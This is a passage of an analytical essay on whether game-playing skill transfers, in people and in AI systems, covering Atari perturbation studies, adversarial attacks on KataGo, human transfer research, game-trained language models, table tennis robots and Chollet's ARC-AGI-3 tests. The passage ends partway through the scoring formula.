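If the strong version of the argument is right, a learner who has mastered one game will need less experience to learn the next. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of learning one task on another, and call it near if the tasks are alike and far if they aren't. Since 1901, they have doubted that practicing one skill makes people better at others. Critics of game-playing programs often complain that a program can be unbeatable at Go and useless at everything else, but this distinguishes programs from people only if years of Go make a person better at other things.

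### Easier versions of Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested near transfer by changing Atari games that programs had already learned. They didn't have the games' code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory as each game ran. They intended most of the changes to make the games easier. A program that fails at an easier game was probably relying on something the change removed, whereas failure at a harder game may only mean that the program isn't good enough yet.

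The researchers tested six deep reinforcement learning programs, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Each had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and none of the changed one. People recruited online practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
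|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
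| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scales, Delfosse and colleagues calculated

change = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

Here S is a player's score on the original game and R is the score of random play, and S′ and R′ are the corresponding scores on the changed game. In Frostbite, where random play scores 71 on the original and 7.5 on the changed version, DQN's change is −96 per cent and people's is +479 per cent. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games they played. IMPALA, the most robust of the six programs, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

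In Pong, a program can play well for the wrong reason. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Programs learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, and they lose this guide when it freezes. Only changing the game exposed the problem. When researchers looked at which parts of the screen affected PPO's network, they found the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the program had learned the game properly.

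People and programs didn't take quite the same test, though. People had 15 minutes to learn the changed version and always played it last, while the programs' weights stayed fixed. People also started from much lower scores in most games, so they had more room to improve. Some games had as few as eight players, so the human averages are rough. The 95 per cent interval for people's score on the easier Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

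Some of the changes also removed the programs' source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo scores by punching monkeys as well as by climbing up to her child, and Delfosse and colleagues note that programs tend to punch monkeys rather than climb. Without monkeys, the programs scored almost nothing. A person looking at the screen guesses that the goal is to reach the child, but the programs had only the score to learn from. It seems harsh to call this a failure of intelligence, since they did what they were rewarded for.

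A change also simplifies a game only for a player who has the relevant knowledge. Dubey and colleagues' players struggled badly when the pictures stopped making sense, and a paddle in a new colour may be just as strange to a network. Delfosse and colleagues tested this with versions of PPO that received maps of the objects instead of the picture. One scored 371 in normal Breakout and 390 with the red paddle and ball, and its score in Pong fell only from 19 to 17. Information about the objects therefore prevents some of the failures, but it didn't help in Kangaroo, where this version's score fell from 1,800 to zero.

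DQN never got the chicken across the road in Freeway when the cars were stopped. This failure is harder to excuse, because the colours, road and reward were unchanged and the chicken only had to walk. IMPALA did get it across, so not every program of this kind has the flaw, but people managed it after less than an hour with the game.

The hypothesis of Silver, Singh and colleagues that reward is enough for intelligence predicts broad ability only for programs in rich environments. Delfosse and colleagues take their results as evidence against it, but the programs they tested had been trained on only one version of each game, so the results don't support that conclusion.

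Researchers had known for years that programs of this kind can be brittle. In *Schema Networks* (2017), the program A3C trained on ordinary Breakout and then played versions with changes such as an extra wall in the middle. It adapted badly, and a program that had learned how objects cause things to happen beat it on every variation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, so that researchers can train a program on some levels and test it on others. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that programs usually train on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, and that standard methods do significantly worse on new levels in all 16 games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) points out that ordinary Atari tests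 don't reveal this weakness, because a program can score well on them without generalising meaningfully.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

The Atari programs might be too weak to have learned their games properly, but KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does, plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against a superhuman version.

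The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by leading the program to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. More calculation helps only a little, since the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. Strong human players can learn the method and use it without a computer, and it also works against other Go programs.

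KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the new versions stopped losing to the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary's wins, with 65,536 positions searched per move |
|---|---|
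| Training from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training adversary and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Still, every attack in the table used rings. People find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to deal with, but the defended programs had apparently learned about particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the usual type of network as the cause and suspect that self-play left such positions unexplored, the danger Tesauro saw in games without dice.

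People have an advantage in this comparison apart from any understanding of rings. The adversary could play any number of games against an opponent that never changed, and no one has trained a program that way against a frozen copy of a human champion. Such a program might well find an embarrassing weakness. But a real champion would keep learning, and would probably stop falling for the trick after a game or two.

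A match in July 2026 suggests that a strong player can adjust after a single defeat. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the second game this way, and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the third as well. Three games with a head start are weak evidence of who is stronger.

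### Does chess make people smarter?

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. People improved less on the new shapes than on the ones they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. A chess master's memory for positions fits this conclusion well, because the patterns a master has learned don't occur outside chess.

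Chess players score higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability, by about half a standard deviation. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) asked whether chess causes the difference or clever people are more likely to take up chess and stay with it. They pooled experiments in which children received chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory training (practice at holding and using information over short periods).

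| Training | Overall gain | Compared with a passive group | Compared with an active group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The gains are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.34 would move an average child from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63 per cent of it, which would be enough to justify a weekly chess lesson. But in the last column the gain is almost zero.

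A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one gets some other new activity. Suppose chess lessons raise maths scores partly because of something in chess, and partly because the children enjoy a new activity, get extra attention and expect to improve. Comparing them with a passive group measures both effects together. An active group also gets most or all of the second effect, so the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of chess alone. For music, this suggests that nearly all of the gain came from enjoyment, attention and expectation, though the two figures come from different sets of studies and one can't simply subtract them. If the other activity also teaches something useful, the comparison will underestimate the effect of the chess or music itself.

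Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks like the ones people practised. The gain was 0.44 standard deviations compared with active control groups and 0.46 compared with passive ones, so the choice of control group hardly mattered here.

The result for music is disputed. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed data from a later study by Sala and Gobet. They found that the study had left out near-transfer effects for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. When they corrected this, they found a significant benefit. They also report that an analysis of many earlier meta-analyses found no far transfer from cognitive training in general.

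Action video games are even more controversial. In 2003 Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier reported that ten hours of a shooting game improved people's visual attention more than ten hours of Tetris. Two teams pooled the training studies in 2018. One found a gain of about a third of a standard deviation and the other found almost none, partly because they included different studies. Active control groups don't settle the matter, because people may expect a shooting game to sharpen their eyesight but not expect Tetris to. Sala and Gobet describe an experiment that compared four action games with different demands, in which players improved only at the abilities their own game exercised. That looks more like transfer through Thorndike and Woodworth's common elements than a general improvement.

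### A narrow skill and a general learner

The usual complaint about Go programs is that their skill doesn't transfer. When the other skill is unrelated to the game (far transfer), human experts fail the same test. Chess doesn't improve a grandmaster's French, and nobody concludes from this that the grandmaster lacks general intelligence. The complaint is much stronger for changed versions of the same game (near transfer), which people usually cope with and programs trained from scratch often don't.

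| | People | Programs trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Changed version of the same game | Usually keep or improve their score | Often lose most of it |
| Unrelated skill | Little or no gain from practice | No gain |
| Learning another game | The same person learns it and can still play the first | The same method learns it in a new network |

The last row matters most for general intelligence. A learner with general abilities can acquire a narrow skill. A grandmaster's chess skill doesn't help with learning French, but the grandmaster can still learn French with the same brain that learned chess. The transfer studies therefore don't refute premise 4 of the argument, which holds that the process that turns practice into skill is part of general intelligence. They test whether practising one thing improves another, while the premise requires only that the same process can learn both.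 But the studies do make it unlikely that long practice at a game is what makes people generally intelligent.

AlphaZero's defenders rely on the same distinction when they credit the training method rather than the trained player. Delfosse and colleagues accept that a general method and a general trained program are separate goals, and they tested only trained programs. The method has a good record in chess, shogi, Go and other games. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of katagomo* lists adaptations of KataGo to Connect6, animal chess and a newly invented game in which each stone pushes back the pieces around it. One entrant at Gomocup (2026), a tournament for five-in-a-row programs, also uses a version of AlphaZero's algorithm.

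But, as Marcus noted, a programmer has to adapt the method to each new game, while the person learning French can manage alone or find a teacher. The method also gains nothing from the games it has already learned. One could measure such a gain as

saving = 1 − (games needed after learning another game / games needed from scratch)

If a chess player needs 600 games to reach a level in shogi that a beginner reaches in 1,000, chess experience has reduced the practice needed by 40 per cent. AlphaZero had no such reduction because it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. None of the studies here measured the reduction in people, though what a chess player knows about checkmate probably helps in shogi.

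So the method is general in that it works on many games, but it doesn't meet the strong version's requirement that playing them make it a better learner.

### Training language models on games

Language models can both play games and answer maths questions, so researchers can use them to test far transfer in a single network. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks shown as grids of text symbols. They updated its weights 100 times, using 1,024 attempts for each update. Its average score on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then gave it 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

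| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 maths problems | 62.29% |
| 100 game tasks | 63.48% |

The model trained on games beat the original by 7.4 percentage points. The other two models serve roughly as active controls, because they also went through reinforcement learning and would share any benefit from the training procedure itself. The games-trained model beat the maths-trained one by 1.2 points. That is a strict comparison, since maths training ought to help with these problems, and it is impressive that games did at least as well.

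The small lead over maths is uncertain, though. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give it a 95 per cent interval of 0.38 to 2.02 points, which accounts for the choice of problems and variation in the model's answers, but not for chance differences between training runs. A second run might favour maths. A game task can also produce endless new levels, while the 100 maths problems stay the same, so the games' advantage may come from their greater variety. Reasoning Gym itself contains games, so some of the transfer is between fairly similar tasks. Results were inconclusive on MathArena, a set of competition maths problems, and SWE-bench, which tests programming on real software.

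In other experiments, training on games also improved performance on other tasks, but the range of tasks varied. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained a model on simplified versions of Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model got better at other games, at planning and at a simulated shopping task, but not at school maths or database questions. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training on visual games improved a model's answers to maths and other academic questions that included pictures, and training on two games helped more than training on either one alone.

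*Stratagem* (2026) offers a reason for the mixed results. If a model is rewarded only for winning, training strengthens whatever led to the win, whether that was sound reasoning or a trick that works in one game. *Stratagem* adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to be useful elsewhere, and reports gains in maths, general reasoning and programming, with the largest in competition maths. These gains are weaker evidence that playing games helps, because the extra reward already favours the kind of reasoning that the tests require.

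These results are the best support so far for the idea that practice at games can improve other abilities, and they go beyond what most studies of children have found. But the models had been trained on a huge amount of text, including a lot of maths, before they played any games. Qwen3.5-4B probably didn't learn much algebra in a hundred updates. It more likely learned to check its steps, keep track of a changing situation or apply its existing knowledge more reliably. AlphaZero had no such knowledge, so similar training on chess alone would give it nothing to apply to an algebra problem.

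## Physical games: robots, bodies and real time

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because each game took a few seconds and needed no physical board. A robot that has to swing a real racket can't practise this way. Critics often make this point when arguing for embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body. Their objection combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

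One claim is that practice in the physical world is limited, because nobody can speed up a rally, run 5,000 copies of a player at once or go back to the middle of a point. *Hierarchical Policy Design* (Mahjourian, Miikkulainen and colleagues, 2018) applies this to robots in general, whose dealings with the world "cannot be parallelized". Another claim is that much of the difficulty of table tennis lies in seeing the ball and moving the racket, and chess programs do neither. The boldest claim is that a learner without a body can't really grasp ideas such as weight, distance and danger, because people get these ideas from moving around and getting hurt.

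### The Dreyfus stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave the best-known account of how practice changes the way a person acts. They set it out in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*.

| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the situation | Changes gear at a set speed |
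| Advanced beginner | Also notices things learned from examples | Changes gear by the sound of the engine |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result | Decides to save time and picks a route for that |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Senses that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees what matters and what to do together | Has already slowed down |

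To show that experts don't depend on calculation, the brothers had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one expert, though, and very fast chess leaves little time to calculate anyway. Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy objected in 2009 that there is little evidence for separate stages and that chess experts rely on analysis more than the brothers allowed.

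The Dreyfus brothers were arguing against the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from human experts. If experts have stopped using rules, such a program can never get past the middle stages. This criticism doesn't apply to a program that learns by trial. Nobody gives it any rules of good play, so it has no novice stage in the brothers' sense. Yet AlphaZero's trained network evaluates a position in a single pass, much as their expert judges one at a glance. On this account, people and AlphaZero become more alike as they learn, despite starting very differently.

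Hubert Dreyfus had criticised AI for its reliance on rules, and he recognised that neural networks changed the argument. In his 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he wrote that a network would learn to generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a similar body.

### Practising in a simulator

Physical practice is slow, so engineers write a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. They train a network there, often with many copies running at once, and load the result into the real robot. A simulator can reproduce chess exactly, but it can only approximate a robot's physical world, so the network may learn habits that depend on the simulator's mistakes. Engineers reduce this risk by varying quantities such as the ball's mass during training, by copying the robot's measured delays, and by correcting the simulated physics with data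 from real play.

In 2023 a drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, used this method to race three champion pilots. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Its network had trained for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a desktop computer, while the pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the pilots. But it had learned only that course, and it couldn't carry on after a crash, whereas the pilots sometimes could. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, flying with a single camera, beat three former world champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi.

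Table tennis is harder to simulate because the opponent decides which balls arrive. Google DeepMind trained its 2024 robot in simulation, starting from balls recorded in real play, then had it play people to record more. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches. It beat every beginner, won 55 per cent of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against advanced ones.

### Ace against the professionals

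Sony's table tennis robot Ace is an arm with eight joints that slides around one end of the table. Walia (2026) reports that in its first published tests, held in April 2025, it beat three of five elite players, who had over ten years' experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average. It lost both matches against professionals. By December, it was beating three of four highly skilled opponents, according to O'Brien (2026).

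Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 best-of-three matches that Ace played against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace won | Ace lost | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 3 | 0 | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 5 | 1 | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 2 | 0 | Yes |
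| Okano | 179 (men) | 2 | 0 | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0 | 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Sony AI says Ace beat seven professionals. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, say it beat eight out of nine, probably because Shiomi played on two dates. Four of the games ended 11–10. International rules require a two-point lead, so the scoring can't have been entirely standard.

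All eight opponents were facing Ace for the first time, which probably helped it. Ryuzaki lost one match 11–3, 11–2 and won the other two. If Sony AI lists the matches in order, he lost first and then worked out how to beat Ace the same day. Igarashi's results show the opposite pattern, so this is only weak evidence of the quick human adjustment that Shin Jin-seo showed against KataGo.

Ace learned its rally strokes entirely in simulation, partly by playing against itself. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes a training technique that physical practice couldn't offer. One network chooses the movements using only the kind of sensor data the real robot will have, while a second network, the critic, evaluates those movements using perfect information about the simulated ball. The critic's better evaluations teach the first network to estimate the ball's path from imperfect data. The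 engineers remove the critic after training.

Ace's practice time is hard to estimate. Walia mentions millions of virtual rallies. If each rally lasted five seconds, two million would take about 2,800 hours and ten million about 13,900. An elite player who trains 20 hours a week for ten years accumulates about 10,400 hours. On these figures, Ace may have practised for more or fewer hours than its human opponents, so we can infer little about sample efficiency from its results.

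Ace's simulated practice also depended on a lot of real play. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated shots started from situations recorded in human games. For the 2026 matches, the team added shots from Ace's earlier opponents and used the new data to correct its models of how the ball flies and bounces. The engineers did not discover that their simulator slowed fast balls too much until players began hitting harder smashes. Some shots that landed on the table in simulation were flying off the end in reality.

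Robots can therefore speed up and copy their practice in drone racing and table tennis, because engineers know the physics well enough to write a good simulator. Somebody still has to play in the real world to find out where the simulator is wrong, so not all of the practice can be sped up or copied this way. No simulator of comparable accuracy exists for a task such as calming a frightened child.

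### How much of the skill is in the hardware?

Mukai and colleagues recorded the strokes of two advanced players and designed Ace's arm to match them, with a full swing every 0.8 seconds and a racket speed of 20 metres a second. Nine ordinary cameras and three sensors that respond to changes in brightness surround the court. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that the team had kept the robot's speed and reach close to a skilled athlete's so that it would have to win by playing well. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table-tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement but thought the cameras left a human opponent, with only two eyes, little chance.

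The reaction times support Billingsley. Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds and an elite player in about 230. A ball moving at 20 metres a second covers 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 metres in the player's, which is longer than the table. A person therefore has to start moving before seeing much of the shot, by reading the opponent's movements and guessing what comes next. Hirano found this very difficult against Ace. Sony AI rewarded the robot for moving early to where it would meet the ball, but Ace can still wait far longer than a person before committing to a movement. Its wins show that a program can learn to control a fast body very well, but they are weak evidence that Ace learned what a human player learns.

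Robots with more humanlike bodies play at a much lower level. The robot in *HITTER* (2025) sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with people. In August 2026 table tennis became an official event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, and Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0. These robots relied on ten cameras around the table to follow the ball, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). One of them exchanged 20 shots with Ding at the opening ceremony. The leader of another team told the Beijing newspaper 新京报 in *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) that Ding had been feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going. At the same games a humanoid rallied with the former tennis champion Zheng Jie,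 fell on its back when she moved it around the court, and got up within seconds, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026).

In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what such a robot learns from self-play. They first trained a simulated humanoid to hit a ball to a chosen spot. They then gave two copies of it the same amount of further training, one with balls launched by a fixed procedure and the other with returns from a second simulated robot. The copy that practised in rallies became more accurate and returned more balls, probably because rallies contain awkward shots that nobody would think to program.

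The researchers then kept the strokes fixed and trained a separate network to choose where to aim. Using the same strokes as its opponents, it won 89 per cent of simulated points against a player that always aimed at the centre, and 73 per cent against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. Each update used 32,768 choices of target, so the first 2,000 updates used more than 65 million strokes, which would take about two years at one stroke a second. People learn to place a shot away from their opponent with far less practice. After training, the real robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, helped by external cameras and a ball model that ignored spin.

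### Atari with a real joystick

None of these robots learned its strokes by hitting real balls. An earlier robot with artificial muscles practised with its real arm, but the balls it swung at during training were simulated. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) notes that this robot needed about 1.5 million time steps of training. Keen Technologies, founded by the game programmer John Carmack, wanted to study learning directly on a robot, using cheap equipment. In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed, Modayil and colleagues describe a robot that plays Atari games using a camera pointed at the screen and three motors that move an ordinary joystick. The parts cost less than 1,000 dollars.

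In a normal Atari experiment the game pauses until the program has chosen its next move, but here it keeps running. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, not counting the time the network takes to choose a move. That delay is close to a person's reaction time, and the game advances ten frames during it.

This delay causes trouble for Q-learning, whose update rule credits an action with whatever appears on the next screen. The robot takes in 30 pictures a second, so a move's effects show up about five pictures later, and the rule would credit them to a later move. The program that Javed and colleagues used gives its network a summary of recent moves along with the picture, which should help. It should also help that the program adds up the reward over 12 pictures, or 0.4 seconds, before relying on its own estimate of what follows. A move's delayed effect usually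 falls within that time.

In his 2025 *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, Carmack reports that most older methods without a model of the game cope with delayed actions fairly well, though their performance drops quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer methods that learn from little play "fall apart", because their models are built on the assumption that every action takes effect at once. Some are also orders of magnitude too slow to choose moves in real time. Two hours of Atari play is therefore not the same for a program like EfficientZero, which searches before each action while the game waits, as for a person, whose game never pauses.

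Telling the program the exact delay would restore much of the lost performance, but Carmack thinks this avoids the problem. Physical delays also vary. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an account of a personal project, reports a measured delay of about 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50, and rejects the usual practice of modelling delay as a fixed queue of waiting actions.

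The hardware also caused problems. Plastic gears wore out, and so did the joystick, because the motors jerked it more roughly than a human player would. Javed and colleagues made the movements smoother and added a reflex that relaxes a motor for a thousandth of a second when its current gets too high. The robots then played six games for five and a half hours at a time, about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The program improved at every game. Its results are in reward per step, so they are hard to compare with the professional tester's scores.

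Researchers moved a trained network to a second robot of the same design, where it played worse in all six games. In Pong it moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing, because small differences between the motors or joysticks had upset its timing. When the researchers let it keep learning in two of the games, its play improved again.

Copying a program perfectly doesn't copy its physical skill perfectly, at least between cheap robots. Ace avoided this problem because its engineers built an arm that behaves almost exactly as the simulator predicts, aiming for an error of less than 0.4 centimetres at the racket. People's bodies grow, tire and age, so people have to keep adjusting. The claim that physical skill depends on a particular body's perception and movement holds up well here. It doesn't rule out a program learning that skill, but the program would need either a very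 predictable body or the chance to keep learning.

### Intelligence without a body

A robot could win every match without understanding anything, so these results are hardly evidence for or against the claim that understanding requires a body. The strongest evidence against that claim comes from programs without bodies. AlphaProof won its medal without handling an object. Language models write software, learn the rules of new games and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. If this work requires understanding, some understanding doesn't require a body.

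People with bodies wrote the text and the proofs these programs learned from, which may explain how a language model can describe a heavy suitcase sensibly. Defenders of embodiment can point this out in reply, but they then give up their original claim, because they accept that a learner can get what it needs from other people's descriptions. The argument from blind and deafblind people doesn't settle the matter for either side, since these people learn through touch and movement.

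Another reply, that the programs only appear to understand, becomes a matter of definition if no achievement without a body could count as evidence of understanding. Hubert Dreyfus's version is better because it predicts that a network without human needs and a human-like body will generalise in ways people find strange. KataGo's mistakes with rings and the Pong programs' reliance on the opponent's paddle fit that prediction. But Ace has a body and still developed a habit its engineers dislike. It hits the ball sooner after the bounce than human players do, even when it would do better to step back. Dreyfus could answer that Ace has no needs and can't get hurt, and nobody has built a robot that would test his full claim.

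The objection therefore holds for physical work, but not as a general requirement for intelligence. Being good at abstract work doesn't make a program good at physical work either. Carmack's notes suggest that anyone who thinks robots with general intelligence are close should ask a dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Most children could do this. Ace, Swift and the joystick robot each have a body or controls that engineers prepared for one kind of task, and none could try the others' games without being rebuilt.

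## Unfamiliar games as a test of general intelligence

A more direct test of general intelligence is to give a learner a game it has never seen and measure how much it has to play to learn it. François Chollet set out the theory for such a test in 2019. The best-known test based on that theory opened in March 2026. Every leading model scored under 1 per cent at the time, but in September a model scored 99.9 per cent.

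### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, criticises AI researchers for measuring progress by skill at particular games. Skill at chess is good evidence of general abilities in a person, but a program may have acquired it without them. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the task goes beyond its training.

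In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value we place on reaching that level. C is a possible course of training that brings the learner to that level, Pr(C) is its probability, and Σ adds up the results for all such courses. If the learner sometimes fails, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and the learner's score falls.

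The fraction at the end matters most. Chollet measures its three parts against the shortest computer program that could solve the task. Prior knowledge, P, is the share of that program that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience, E, adds up the useful information that is new to the learner at each step of training. Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the program still missing when the learner's starting state is combined with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

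Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with a P of 0.1. The first needs an E of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second needs an E of 1.1, so its fraction is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The first is therefore four times as intelligent on this task. E can be greater than 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and E includes each repetition.

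E therefore counts AlphaZero's 44 million games only as far as they contained something useful about chess that the program had not yet absorbed. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for AlphaZero or for a person, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. The formula instead serves as a guide to designing tests.

It also explains how unlimited practice can produce skill without intelligence. Chollet's example is a program that stores game situations in a table, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited training data, this program could master any video game. More data would improve its play but not its ability to handle situations unlike those in the data. In the formula, this practice raises E. It also lowers GD, because training that covers nearly every situation leaves little to generalise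 to. A designer can also give a program skill by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

AlphaZero is better than such a table. It trained on at most a few billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in chess, so it must generalise to new positions. But it generalises only within chess, and KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that this kind of generalisation can have large gaps even within one game.

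*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence, but argues that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to it. For example, a program that could already solve every problem people care about would have nothing left to learn. Its generalization difficulty (GD) would be close to zero, and so would its intelligence, which most people would find absurd.

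Chollet replies in his paper that he wants a definition that gives researchers something useful to aim at, and that he doesn't claim his is the "one true" definition. This is a fair answer, but it limits what a good score can prove. Passing a test based on his definition shows that a program learns new tasks efficiently, but anyone who means more than that by "intelligence" can remain unconvinced.

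### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on his definition. The early tests were puzzles in which the solver works out a pattern from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and nothing moves until the player acts.

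The designers tried to minimize the role of prior knowledge. The games rely only on ideas that psychologists think people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, so a player gets none of the clues that helped Dubey and colleagues' players find the key and the door. To check that two games were different, the designers looked at whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with the opening levels, which serve as a tutorial.

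Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that practising on those should help less.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco. Participants attended 90-minute sessions, had one attempt at each game, and earned a five-dollar bonus for each game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation included a game in the set only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level.

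ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

### How the scoring works

The score measures how many actions a player needs, because actions are what a learner spends to find out about a game. For each level,

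S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

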